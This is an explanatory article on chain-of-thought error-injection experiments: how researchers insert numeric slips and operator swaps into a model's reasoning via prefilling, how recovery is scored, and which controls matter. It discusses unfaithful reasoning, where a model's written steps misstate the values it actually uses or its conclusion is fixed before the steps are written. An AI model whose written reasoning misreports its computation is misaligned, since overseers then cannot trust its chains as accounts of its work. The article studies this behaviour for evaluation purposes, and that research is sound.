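# Injecting errors into language-model reasoning: how robustness is measured, and whether the injected errors should resemble the model's own

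## Chains of thought and the idea of inserting an error into one

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Before answering a hard question, it usually writes out intermediate steps, which researchers call a chain of thought. To test this reasoning by error injection, an experimenter takes a correct chain, puts a mistake into one step, and lets the model continue from there. The model has recovered if its final answer is still right, and the error has propagated if it leads to a wrong answer.

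Since 2023, researchers have used the test both to find out whether a model's answer depends on its written steps and to measure how well the model handles mistakes. Some choose edits that resemble the mistakes a model makes on its own, and argue that the results then apply better to ordinary use.

### How a model writes, and how it continues someone else's text

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, defined a chain of thought as a series of intermediate reasoning steps that lead to the final output. One of their examples asks how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the prompt included a sample question with only a final answer. When the sample answer also showed its steps, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and so reached the correct answer.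 With eight such samples in the prompt, Google's PaLM 540B achieved the best score then recorded on a standard set of school math word problems. Developers have since built reasoning models, which write long chains without any samples in the prompt. They train these models to do so, usually by reinforcement learning (rewarding outputs that turn out well), or train a smaller model to imitate an existing reasoning model.

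The mechanism underneath is the same in all of them. A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling rule picks one, the program appends it, and the computation runs again on the longer text. For a text of n tokens this amounts to

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁).

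Each factor depends on the tokens before it, so a number written in the first step can help the model with the third, and a wrong number can cause an error there.

The formula has no term for who wrote the text, so if a person types the first half of a solution, the model computes the next token from it just as it would from its own words. Whether the model then behaves the same way has to be tested by experiment. In a chat system the whole conversation is one long text, with markers that show whose turn it is. The experimenter can put chosen words after the marker that opens the model's turn, which developers call prefilling. Anthropic explained in its older documentation for Claude models that the response continues from where the supplied text ends. For reasoning models, the supplied text goes inside the reasoning itself. In the 2025 paper *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover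 from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, for example, the experimenters prefilled an unhelpful thought and left out the marker that closes the reasoning, so that the model could still reconsider it. The text up to and including the edited step is the prefix, and whatever the model writes after it is the continuation.

Not every developer allows this. According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, Claude models from version 4.6 on reject requests that end in a prefilled turn. API users also receive Claude's reasoning only in encrypted form, according to the company's *Preserved thinking*. Outsiders therefore cannot run the experiment in this form on the newest Claude models, and much of the evidence comes from models whose weights anyone can download.

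### The basic experiment on one problem

In one problem from GSM8K, the set of school word problems just mentioned, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies in a week, and 16 people share them equally. How many cookies does each person get? The solution has three steps. In the version below, the experimenter has changed the result of the second step from 96 to 80.

| | Correct chain | Edited chain, model recovers | Edited chain, error propagates |
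|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 (prefix) | 4 × 2 = 8 dozen | 4 × 2 = 8 dozen | 4 × 2 = 8 dozen |
| Step 2 (prefix) | 12 × 8 = 96 cookies | 12 × 8 = **80** cookies | 12 × 8 = **80** cookies |
| Step 3 (continuation) | 96 ÷ 16 = 6 | Wait, 12 × 8 is 96, so 96 ÷ 16 = 6 | 80 ÷ 16 = 5 |
| Answer | 6 | 6 | 5 |

With the value 80, the last division gives a whole number. With 86 instead, each person would get 5.375 cookies, and the odd result could reveal the mistake. A model can also recover without comment by writing 96 ÷ 16 = 6 as if the 80 were not there, and scorers have to decide whether to count that the same as an explicit correction.

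In 2021 many would have expected the outcome in the right-hand column. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues wrote in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) that models which generate text token by token "have no mechanism to correct their own errors", and that solutions which veer off course quickly become unrecoverable. But the question and the line with 8 dozen are still in the edited text, so a model can work out 96 again by going back to either, and the experiment measures whether it does.

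Four test sets supply most of the problems.

- GSM8K, which Cobbe and colleagues released, holds about 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic.
- MATH, introduced in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021), consists of 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, in seven subjects and at five levels of difficulty.
- MMLU, from *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), is a multiple-choice exam of 57 tasks, from elementary subjects to professional psychology.
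- BIG-Bench Hard is a set of 23 varied reasoning tasks on which, as *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) recounts, no model had beaten the average human rater when its compilers chose them.

BIG-Bench Hard is no longer hard for the best models, which scored above 90 percent on it by early 2025. Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025) reported this in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, where they proposed a replacement.

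### Where the method came from

Wei and colleagues read chains of thought from LaMDA, another Google model, to check whether the reasoning was sound. Of 50 chains that ended in a correct answer, 48 were sound throughout. Of 50 that ended in a wrong answer, 46 percent were almost right, apart from a slip such as a calculation error or a missing step. Sound chains therefore tend to accompany correct answers, but this does not show that the chain produces the answer, because a model could reach the answer by some other route and write a sound chain to match. Testing whether the answer depends on the chain requires changing the chain and seeing whether the answer changes.

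Gao (2023) altered numbers in GSM8K chains that had led OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to correct answers. Gao picked a number in each chain at random, replaced it with a random number within three of the original, deleted everything after it and had the model write the rest again. A model that strictly followed its own working would nearly always have reached a wrong answer. GPT-4 still reached the right answer 68 percent of the time, and GPT-3.5 33 percent of the time, though the samples were small (n = 100 for each). On problems that GPT-4 could solve with a chain but not by answering immediately, it was still right 65 percent of the time after the change, so it cannot simply have known those answers beforehand.

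Gao also studied which tokens depended on which, using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among several contributors. For this, Gao edited the text by blanking out numbers. In the one example Gao measured, credit spread more widely over the earlier numbers in more capable models. That would fit the recoveries, since one corrupted copy of a value may not mislead a model that draws the value from several places in the text. This mechanism is a guess, though, and Gao left the question open.

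A few months later, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) turned the idea into a systematic test in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They asked whether chains of thought are faithful, meaning that the stated reasoning accurately represents the process behind the answer. One kind of unfaithfulness is post-hoc reasoning, where the conclusion is fixed before the model writes the steps. In that case, a mistake in the steps should not change the answer.

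Their model had 175 billion parameters and had been trained with human feedback to be a helpful assistant. They gave it eight multiple-choice tests and sampled 100 chains for every question. The chains were short, averaging four sentences.

1. They picked a sentence and asked a second model, which had not had the assistant training, to rewrite it with at least one mistake. The prompt showed three examples of how to do this.
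2. They put the faulty sentence in place of the original and deleted everything after it.
3. They let the first model write the rest of the chain.
4. They asked for the single most likely answer and compared it with the answer from the untouched chain.

One question asks what share of all "Huhulians" own at least four televisions, given that 30 percent own a television and 24 percent of those own at least four. The original chain multiplied the two percentages and got 7.2 percent, which was one of the options. The rewritten sentence used 20 percent instead of 24. The model continued from there to 6 percent, which was not an option, and chose 4.67 percent.

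To summarize a test in one number, Lanham and colleagues plotted how often the answer stayed the same against how far into the chain the mistake fell, then measured the area above the curve. This area is roughly the share of answers that changed, averaged over positions, so a value of 0 means the mistakes never changed the answer.

| Test | Accuracy without a chain (%) | Accuracy with a chain (%) | Area over the curve, mistakes added |
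|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 28 | 43 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic, civil-service exam) | 42 | 43 | 0.31 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 71 | 66 | 0.23 |
| MMLU | 68 | 71 | 0.21 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 59 | 63 | 0.20 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 82 | 84 | 0.15 |
| ARC Challenge (school science, harder) | 88 | 90 | 0.11 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96 | 96 | 0.07 |

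Inserting a mistake into the chain changed about half the answers on algebra questions and about one in fourteen on easy science questions. The effect was mostly smaller where the model did better without a chain. Lanham and colleagues offer one explanation, which is that a model already scoring 96 percent has little need of the chain. However, a chain can influence answers without making them more accurate. On LogiQA the chain raised accuracy by only one point, yet mistakes in it changed nearly a third of the answers. On HellaSwag the chain lowered accuracy but still influenced the model's answers.

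These figures need careful interpretation because the score records whether an answer changed, and more than half of the original answers on AQuA were wrong, so a change did not always reduce accuracy. The experimenters estimated that the second model produced a plausible mistake at least 80 percent of the time, so a fair number of edits may not have been real tests. Each continuation was also a new random sample, so some answers would presumably have changed even without a mistake in the prefix.

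The paper's often-cited finding on model size comes from comparing the answer a model gave with a full chain to the one it gave with none. Lanham and colleagues used this comparison to save computing time, instead of inserting mistakes across their range of models, because it had ranked the eight tests in much the same order. On seven of the eight, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than the one with 175 billion. On sums of 2 to 16 numbers, the chain mattered less for larger models and for easier sums. This part of the study did not test whether larger models are less affected by an inserted error, though that is a reasonable inference and Gao's results for two OpenAI models are consistent with it.

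### The same edit, a different question

Both of these early studies asked whether the written reasoning drives the answer. Jia and Mu (2026) ask the same question in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*. With Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, they found that errors propagated in 3.9 percent of continuations on GSM8K and 40.9 percent on BIG-Bench Hard. They concluded that the chain constrains the answer mainly when the task is hard for the model.

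Other studies used the same procedure to measure how robust the reasoning is. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) disrupted the correct chains of nine reasoning models in seven ways, including inserting a wrong step and inserting an invented mathematical fact. In most conditions the models recovered on nearly every problem. *Can Large Reasoning Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* (2025) had a model write one subtle error into the opening of a solution for each of 100 MATH problems, and measured the skill of recovering from it.

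The change of question also reverses how the effect of model size is judged. Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, tested 13 models and found that small models lost 50 to 60 percent of their accuracy when mathematical errors were inserted, while large models lost much less. They count this as a benefit of scale. Lanham and colleagues found that the chain had less influence in larger models, and they called those models less faithful.

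## How a numeric slip or an operator swap is made

Whatever they want to learn from the chain, experimenters have to turn "insert a mistake" into a rule that a program can apply to hundreds or thousands of chains. In arithmetic they mostly use two edits. A numeric slip changes one number, usually by a small amount. An operator swap replaces an arithmetic operator, usually with its inverse, so that + becomes − and × becomes ÷. The procedure around the edit varies little:

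1. Give the model a set of problems and have it write a chain of thought for each.
2. Keep the chains that end in the correct answer.
3. Split each chain into steps, for example at line breaks or at the end of sentences.
4. Choose the step to edit.
5. Find a number or an operator in that step.
6. Change it according to the rule.
7. Delete everything after the edit.
8. Give the model the question and the remaining prefix, and let it continue.
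9. Read off the final answer and compare it with the correct one.

Step 2 is meant to make the inserted mistake the only one in the prefix. A chain can contain errors and still reach the correct answer, so Yee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, also read the chains and dropped any with faulty or unnecessary reasoning. For each of three models (GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B), they then drew 300 chains from each of four sets of word problems. To grade a continuation, they used a second query that asked the model to complete the sentence "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is" and took the first number in its reply.

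Jia and Mu kept only chains with a correct answer and at least three steps, which left 760 of 879 GSM8K questions for their main model. Aravindan and Kejriwal instead edited the written solutions that come with GSM8K and cut them off after the edit, so all 13 of their models continued the same text, which none of them had written.

### How large a slip is

Studies that inject numeric slips use different rules for changing the number. In *Not All Errors Are Created Equal*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) wanted edits that look like the miscalculations of Qwen2.5-7B, the small open model they worked with. They added or subtracted "a small, fixed constant value". They do not give the constant, but their two examples change 30 to 25 and 120 to 115, which suggests it is 5.

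Yee and colleagues used regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text, to find every number in the question and the chain. They grouped the numbers with equal values, picked a group at random and shifted it by −3, −2, −1, 1, 2 or 3, as Gao had done. In a separate experiment they compared a shift of 1 with a shift of 101.

Jia and Mu made their edits a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the chain. Their standard rule doubles the number and adds three, so 2 becomes 7. They also tried milder versions that add one or only double the number. In one printed example, 3 becomes 7, but the standard rule would give 9, so the examples are a slightly unreliable guide to what the program did.

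Two more rules come from studies that used faulty chains for training rather than testing. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (Misra, Vinod and Dai, 2026) multiplies the result of an equation by a random factor, drawn from a distribution fitted to the calculation errors of the study's own small model. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (Wu, Kapur and colleagues, 2025) has models multiply four-digit numbers and edits individual digits.

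Half of the edits that Wu and colleagues made to addition steps were carrying mistakes. In one example, the program changes the answer to 9,872 + 86,380 from 96,252 to 106,252 by treating a column that adds up to nine as if it added up to ten. The rest replaced one digit (25 percent of all addition edits), replaced two neighboring digits (20 percent), or added or subtracted a random whole number of up to 10 or up to 100 (5 percent).

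The cookie problem from the previous section shows how much the rules differ. Its second step was 12 × 8 = 96, and the table lists the possible replacements for 96 under each rule.

| Study | Rule | 96 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Add or subtract a constant | 91 or 101, if the constant is 5 |
| Yee and colleagues, standard | Shift by up to 3 | 93, 94, 95, 97, 98 or 99 |
| Yee and colleagues, large | Add 101 | 197 |
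| Jia and Mu, standard | Double and add 3 | 195 |
| Misra and colleagues | Multiply by a random factor | Within about 4 of 96 half the time; below 72 or above 128 about one time in ten |
| Wu and colleagues, one digit | Replace a digit | For example 91 or 36 |

None of the whole numbers in the first four rows divides evenly among the 16 people, so each could reveal the mistake in the next step, as 86 would. To keep a slip hidden, an experimenter has to look ahead to the later steps, and none of these rules requires that.

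A numeric slip can still look unrealistic when its size is taken from real errors. In an example from Misra and colleagues, six students times two comes to 10.41722 students. The error is ordinary in size relative to the correct value of 12, but hardly any person or model would write 10.41722 as a number of students.

### Where the changed number stands

Yee and colleagues distinguished three kinds of slip because the same shift can be easy or hard to repair, depending on how much of the correct information remains in the text.

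- A copying error changes a number that already appears correctly in the question or earlier in the chain. Josie's farm has 10 acres and yields 5 tons of grapes per acre, but the edited chain starts to multiply 10 by 7.
- A calculation error changes a value where it first appears, just after the chain has worked it out. Terry needs 60 yogurts, which the shop sells in fours, and the edited chain gives 60 ÷ 4 as 16 instead of 15.
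- A propagated calculation error changes a newly calculated value and also its next mention. Carmen has $100 and Samantha has $25 more. The edited chain says that Samantha has $123, then repeats the $123 when it turns to Daisy, who has $50 more than Samantha.

The model can repair a copying error by looking back at the original number. A calculation error has no earlier correct copy, so the model has to redo the calculation. A propagated error repeats the wrong result, so the model also has to reject two mentions that agree. Consistent with this, GPT-4 recovered most often from copying errors and least often from propagated ones.

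Other studies mix these kinds of error. Jia and Mu change "She buys 3 more apples" to "7 more apples", which is a copying error because it contradicts the question. But the edited step also uses the wrong number to compute a new total, 5 + 7 = 12, so the error has already spread before the model continues the reasoning.

It also matters where the experimenter cuts the text. Yee and colleagues deleted everything after the changed number, including the rest of the sentence, so the model could respond to the error immediately but could also alter the number itself. In their yogurt example, the finished chain reads 16.5, which cannot result from shifting 15 by a whole number. The model seems to have continued the inserted 16 as a decimal by adding ".5".

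In their example with Samantha, the model calculated Daisy's money from the wrong figure, $123, and got $173, but it used Samantha's correct $125 in the final sum. The total came to $398. The right answer is $400, and using $123 throughout would have given $396. A grader who looks only at the final answer records a failure, although the model corrected one of the two wrong values.

### Whether the result changes with the operator

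If the experimenter keeps the whole edited step and cuts the reasoning after it, they must also decide whether the program should recalculate an equation's result when it changes the left side.

Zhang and colleagues use a problem about a baker who makes 120 cookies, sells a quarter of them and then bakes 30 more. The correct chain is 120 ÷ 4 = 30 sold, 120 − 30 = 90 left, and 90 + 30 = 120 in the end. Suppose a program swaps the operator in the first step.

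| Version of step 1 | Value passed on | Answer if the model simply carries on |
|---|---|---|
| 120 ÷ 4 = 30 (original) | 30 | 120 − 30 + 30 = 120 |
| 120 × 4 = 30 (result kept) | 30 | 120 − 30 + 30 = 120 |
| 120 × 4 = 480 (result recalculated) | 480 | 120 − 480 + 30 = −330 |

Swapping the operator in "120 ÷ 4 = 30" gives "120 × 4 = 30". A model can detect this error by checking the arithmetic, without knowing what the problem is about. But the 30 is still correct, so a model that copies it into the next step without checking will get the right answer, and the experimenter will count this as a recovery.

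In "120 × 4 = 480" the arithmetic is correct, but the step uses the wrong operation. To detect the error, the model has to check the step against the question or recognize that nobody can sell 480 cookies out of 120. The two versions therefore test different abilities, and only the recalculated one carries a wrong value into later steps.

Numeric slips involve the same choice. A program that changes the 4 in "120 ÷ 4 = 30" to a 5 can keep the old result and write "120 ÷ 5 = 30", which is false but still passes the correct value to later steps. It can also recompute the result and write "120 ÷ 5 = 24", which is correct arithmetic but passes on a wrong value. If the program changes only the result, as in "120 ÷ 4 = 25", the line is false and the value passed on is wrong.

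Recalculation also makes the errors from operator swaps much larger than most numeric slips. Replacing a + b with a − b lowers the result by 2b, and replacing a ÷ b with a × b multiplies it by b², which is a factor of 16 in the baker's first step. A swap in the last step, from 90 + 30 = 120 to 90 − 30 = 60, gives a believable number of cookies, so how noticeable the edit is depends on which step it changes.

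Misra and colleagues state that their program recalculates the result after an operator swap, so that 12 × 3/2 = 18 becomes 12 × 3 × 2 = 72, and then carries the new value through the rest of the chain. If a swap leads to division by zero, the program uses a large constant, about 2.9 billion, to avoid crashing.

Aravindan and Kejriwal create mathematical errors by changing only the stated result, as in 9 × 4 = 15, and do not swap operators. The result therefore never matches the calculation, and it can be far off, as in one example where $40 − $7 comes to $89. Yee and colleagues change only numbers and cut the text immediately afterwards, so there is no later text to make consistent with the change.

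Neither of the two studies that test operator swaps on GSM8K specifies whether the result of the edited step was recalculated. Zhang and colleagues say that they replaced the main operator in a step with its inverse and avoided invalid operations such as division by zero. That precaution makes most sense if they recalculated the result. One of their findings also suggests that they did. After a swap in the last step of a three-step chain, Qwen2.5-7B gave the right answer only 39 percent of the time. Such a large drop would be odd if the edited line still ended with the correct answer.

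Jia and Mu recalculate the total in their example of a changed number, but they give no worked example of an operator swap. In their GSM8K runs with Gemma-2-9B, operator swaps led to a wrong answer in only 2.6 percent of continuations. That low rate would fit a program that changed the operator but left the correct result in place, though it could equally reflect how easy the problems were for the model, since number changes did little harm there either. Still, the two studies may well have used the same name for different edits, so their figures for operator swaps can't safely be compared directly until someone checks their code.

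Some operator swaps use an operator other than the inverse, or change a word instead of a symbol. *SMART* (2025), which asks models to find errors in a given chain, picks any other operator at random, so 120 ÷ 4 could also become 120 + 4 or 120 − 4. *C2-Faith* (2026), which has language models judge altered chains, counts changing "add 19x" to "subtract 19x" as an operator swap. An instruction like this has no result to recalculate, and a program that looks only for symbols would miss it.

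### Edits that test nothing

Some edits cannot change the answer even if the model follows them faithfully. Let x be a value in the chain and f(x) the answer that the remaining steps produce from it when carried out correctly. Changing x to x′ tests the model only if

f(x′) ≠ f(x).

The simplest way for an edit to fail is to change a number that the answer doesn't depend on. A pattern that matches digits will also match step numbers and the 7 in "horse #7", and Yee and colleagues had to deal with both. Rounding can also leave the answer unchanged. If 130 pupils travel in buses with 40 seats, they need four buses, and they still need four if the edit changes 130 to 128. A model that uses the altered number without noticing the error still gives the correct answer, so the score overstates its ability to recover.

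An edit can also have no effect. Yee and colleagues leave zero out of their list of shifts, but Wu and colleagues add a random whole number between −10 and 10, which includes zero if the description is taken literally. Swapping + for − before a zero leaves the result unchanged, as does swapping × for ÷ before a one. Misra and colleagues exclude multiplication and division by one from another of their edits, which adds an unnecessary operation to a step.

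Errors that cancel are harder to catch. The program that Misra and colleagues describe overwrites the old result wherever it appears later in the chain. In the baker's problem, the number of cookies sold and the number newly baked are both 30, so the program, applied literally, would replace both with the wrong result. The first step would become 120 × 4 = 480, the second 120 − 480 = −360, and the third −360 + 480 = 120. The chain would end in the correct answer despite being wrong from the first step on.

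A similar collision can occur with one of the edits in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026), a study of whether judge models read the reasoning they grade. To make a chain support a wrong final answer, the experimenters replaced every occurrence of the correct answer with the same wrong number. In the baker's chain, 120 is both the correct answer and the starting number of cookies, so this edit would also misstate a fact given in the problem.

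The model itself can cancel an injected error by making a second one. Jia and Mu instructed their judge model to label a continuation as ignoring the edit if it partly follows the edit but reaches the correct answer through a compensating mistake, since the edit did not affect the final answer. The label is defensible, but it groups continuations that reach the correct answer by luck with those that keep to the correct value.

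Finally, a program may find nothing to change. Misra and colleagues required an equation with an equals sign, at least one operator, and a result that reappeared in later equations. Of 7,473 GSM8K solutions, 6,913 met these requirements. The others mostly skipped steps or left them implied. GSM8K marks each calculation in its solutions with special brackets, but chains that models write are less tidy. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, Natalia sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May. The model writes that the number for May "is 24" without showing the division, so only the last of its three steps, 48 + 24 = 72, contains an operator to swap.

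If the program returns such a chain unchanged and the experimenter does not notice, it enters the results as a successful recovery. How many edits of each kind are made can also shift an average. With 760 GSM8K chains and three positions, Jia and Mu had 2,280 opportunities for each kind of edit, but they made 1,714 operator swaps and only 475 number changes. The chains probably did not lack numbers, because later runs with milder changes produced about 1,950 continuations each. Operator swaps made up nearly four fifths of the edits behind their overall GSM8K result, in which 3.9 percent of errors propagated.

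One remedy is to check the edits by hand. Yee and colleagues reviewed every edited chain and kept only those in which following the error would lead to a wrong answer. They also removed cases in which the program had misclassified the slip, for instance because an earlier mention of the number was written as a word ("half") or in another format (70% for 0.7). Between 196 and 295 of each 300 edited chains remained, so the check removed up to about a third of a sample.

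If a chain consists of explicit equations, a program can do part of this work by carrying the wrong value through to the end and rejecting the edit if the answer stays the same. The program should also compare the text before and after the edit. If the text is the same, the experimenter should record the edit as not made, leave the case out of the recovery rate, and report the number of such cases.

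### Errors written by another model

An experimenter can have a second language model write the mistake instead of using rules, as Lanham and colleagues did, which allows a wider range of errors. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) used Llama 3.1 405B, with a list of suggestions that includes changing a number and switching an operator. The list also has changes that a search for digits and symbols would probably miss, such as turning "60% of $5" into "60% more than $5" or confusing "per hour" with "per minute". For *Can Large Reasoning Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?*, GPT-4o-mini wrote both calculation errors, such as a flipped sign or a dropped term, and errors in which a theorem is misapplied.

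The drawback of this method is that researchers have less control over the error. Wu and colleagues tried it before they settled on rules, and found that the model often flagged its own mistake or wrote an implausible one. A flagged error can't be used to measure whether another model can find it, so many prompts forbid flagging. *Subtle Errors in Reasoning* (2024), which used inserted errors to train models, lists ten wordings of the instruction to switch two terms in a calculation, and all ten include a warning not to draw attention to the mistake.

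*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses an even stricter prompt, which bans words such as "mistake" and "should be" and requires GPT-5 to stop immediately after the faulty calculation. GPT-5 receives the question and the correct answer and writes a new opening in the style of a reasoning model, with phrases like "Okay, so...", rather than editing an existing chain. It must put the error in the earliest plausible calculation. The result may read more naturally than a chain with one altered digit, but the tested model wrote none of the text it continues, and the experimenter can no longer vary the position of the error.

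A model told to insert errors can also fail to follow its instructions or add unrequested errors. Misra and colleagues preferred to carry wrong values forward with a program because language models sometimes get the arithmetic wrong, which puts two errors in a chain that should contain one. Rules also let anyone repeat an edit exactly and know the size and place of every slip. But they work only on text that matches an expected format, and they can produce implausible values, as in the example of the 10.41722 students.

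The two methods can be combined. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) prompts a model to make exactly one natural-looking slip that changes the final answer, and gives an example in which two oranges at $3 each cost $5. The model must return the altered chain and the wrong answer in separate fields, so that a program can easily check that the answer differs from the correct one. This check does not show whether the chain contains only one mistake.

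Researchers can also sort altered steps by comparing them with the originals. *C2-Faith* classifies a change as a numeric or operator swap if the old and new steps are more than 90 percent alike as strings of characters and differ in the numbers or in an operator. This recovers some of the information that a rule would have supplied from the start. Wu and colleagues remark that carefully building a prompt with examples starts to resemble writing a rule-based program, especially if the goal is to control how often each type of error occurs. They suspect that having models write the errors may be the only method that works on a large scale for more complicated reasoning, where few steps are equations.

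## What the score measures: correction, bypass and propagation

Studies use several scores to summarize the results once a model has continued the edited chains, and these scores can rank the same models differently. None of them shows how a model that answered correctly got past the error.

### Four scores from one set of continuations

Suppose an experimenter takes 100 correct chains, injects one error into each, and has the model write eight continuations from every edited prefix. The model also writes eight continuations from each prefix without the edit, which is the clean-prefix control. The unedited prefixes lead to the correct answer in 720 of 800 continuations. The edited ones give this result:

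| Chains | Correct continuations per chain | Correct in total |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8 of 8 | 400 |
| 20 | 5 of 8 | 100 |
| 20 | 2 of 8 | 40 |
| 10 | 0 of 8 | 0 |
| **100** | | **540 of 800** |

Let N be the number of chains and m the number of continuations per chain. For chain i, let kᵢ be the number of correct continuations with the edit and cᵢ the number without it.

| Measure | Formula | In the example |
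|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, C | Σcᵢ / (N · m) | 720 / 800 = 90% |
| Recovery rate, R | Σkᵢ / (N · m) | 540 / 800 = 67.5% |
| Accuracy drop | C − R | 22.5 points |
| Ratio of edited to clean accuracy | R / C | 0.75 |
| Majority robustness | Share of chains with kᵢ > m/2 | 70 / 100 = 70% |

The drop and the ratio can rank models' robustness differently. If a weaker model's accuracy falls from 40 percent to 25, it loses fewer points (15) than the model in the example, but it keeps only 0.625 of its accuracy, compared with 0.75 for that model. A drop is therefore hard to interpret without the clean accuracy. Aravindan and Kejriwal, for instance, report an average drop of about 9 percent when the injected error is a faulty unit conversion. They advise caution with this figure because many questions do not specify the answer's unit.

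Von Recum and colleagues introduced majority robustness. They sampled eight continuations of each edited chain and counted the chain as robust if at least five reached the correct answer. They also counted chains with at least one correct answer (90 percent in the example) and chains with all eight correct (50 percent). They prefer the majority because a single unlucky sample rarely changes it, but it also hides failures when most continuations are correct. If each continuation independently has a 90 percent chance of being correct, at least five of eight will be correct 99.5 percent of the time. With an 80 percent chance, the figure is still 94 percent. So the near-perfect scores that von Recum and colleagues found are compatible with a model that fails in one continuation out of ten.

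### Why the unedited prefix has to be run as well

The original chains all ended in the correct answer, but accuracy falls to 90 percent even when no error is inserted, because a model that samples its words at random can solve a problem once and fail the next time. The inserted errors therefore account for 22.5 points of the drop from 100 to 67.5 percent.

Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, show how large this effect can be. They cut chains from five reasoning models three quarters of the way through and had the models rewrite the rest from the unchanged prefix. Chains that had ended in the correct answer reached it again between 45.0 and 95.5 percent of the time, depending on the model and on which of four difficult math and science problem sets it was solving. These averages cover only problems that the model sometimes solved and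 sometimes failed, so the effect should be smaller on a test such as GSM8K, where a strong model rarely fails.

Von Recum and colleagues kept only problems that all their models had solved, so that any later failures would come from the edits. Iwase and colleagues' results show that one correct solution does not guarantee this, though taking the majority of eight continuations removes much of the noise.

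Other experimenters, such as Jia and Mu or Yee and colleagues, avoid the randomness by having the model always choose the most probable token. An unedited prefix should then lead back to the original answer almost automatically, so the control reveals little. But any change to the text, even a harmless one, might still change how the model continues. A reworded prefix without an error can test for this. When von Recum and colleagues had another model paraphrase the chain up to the cut, accuracy fell even though the paraphrase was meant to preserve the content. Some of the accuracy lost after an injected error may likewise come from changing the text rather than from the error itself.

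Another control is to run the models without the chain. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) gives models a chain that states a conflicting answer and counts how often they adopt it. It then subtracts a baseline measured in runs where the models see only the question. Without this step, an experimenter could think the chain caused mistakes that the model makes anyway.

### Whether a recovery counts for the model or against it

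In the cookie problem, a model can point out that the 80 is wrong (self-correction) or write 96 ÷ 16 = 6 without comment (silent bypass). The recovery rate is the same either way.

Researchers who study robustness count both correction and bypass as successes. Someone who uses a model to solve problems mainly wants correct answers, and a model that still gives them after a mistake is more reliable than one that doesn't. On this view, it hardly matters whether the model mentions the error.

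Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, count silent correction, where the model fixes an error without saying so, as a failure of the written chain. In their example, a model calculates the perimeter of a right triangle whose shorter sides are 5 and 12 cm. It writes that the longest side is 16 cm, but then adds 13, the correct length, and gets 30. Using the written length would give 33. The text does not show where the 13 came from, so it is an incomplete account of how the model reached the answer.

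Barez and colleagues still consider such a chain partly useful. The answer is correct, and a reader can spot the contradiction without access to the model's internals. The answer may also depend on the faulty step, which at least established that the calculation needed the longest side.

Their argument is weaker for injected errors. In the triangle example, the model wrote the 16 itself, so its own text misreports the value it went on to use. In an injection experiment, the experimenter writes the wrong number. If the model ignores the edit, its answer does not depend on that piece of text, but the original chain may still have described the model's calculation accurately. Jia and Mu, who measure only whether the chain constrains the answer, acknowledge that frequent bypassing is compatible with a chain that faithfully reflects the model's computation.

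The two readings are compatible because one concerns the answer and the other concerns the text. A model that silently bypasses an error can be trusted to answer that problem, but a person or program checking its chain for mistakes would raise a false alarm. If the model instead points out the error and corrects it, the written steps support the answer again and both readings are favorable. A recovery rate is therefore much more informative when the experimenter also reports how many recoveries were silent.

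A correct final answer doesn't show whether the model corrected an injected error or bypassed it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that early errors often trigger "latent self-correction mechanisms" in the model. But they measured how often the final answer was wrong, and that rate would be the same if the model had bypassed those errors instead of correcting them.

The same ambiguity arises when nobody has edited the chain. In *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning about a supplied text, 49.5 percent of the chains that had at least one step unfaithful to the text still reached the correct answer. In one example, the model fell back on a fact it had memorized. In another, it partly recognized the problem and adjusted its conclusion.

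### Faithful and unfaithful recovery

Yee and colleagues separated the two kinds of recovery by hand. In their main definition, a recovery is faithful if the model explicitly identifies the error before recovering, and unfaithful if it never identifies the error in writing.

They also counted a recovery as faithful if the model redid the calculation, or wrote the correct value directly after the wrong one, without comment. Following the false 80 with "12 × 8 = 96" would count as faithful, although the model never says there was an error. They counted a recovery as unfaithful if the correct value reappeared with no visible source, or if the model wrote something incoherent after the error. A stricter scorer would therefore call some of their faithful recoveries silent bypasses.

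The table shows their results on GSM8K when the injected error raised a number by one.

| Model | All recoveries (%) | Faithful (%) | Unfaithful (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 79.0 | 50.7 | 28.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 67.7 | 2.7 | 65.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 31.7 | 2.6 | 29.2 |

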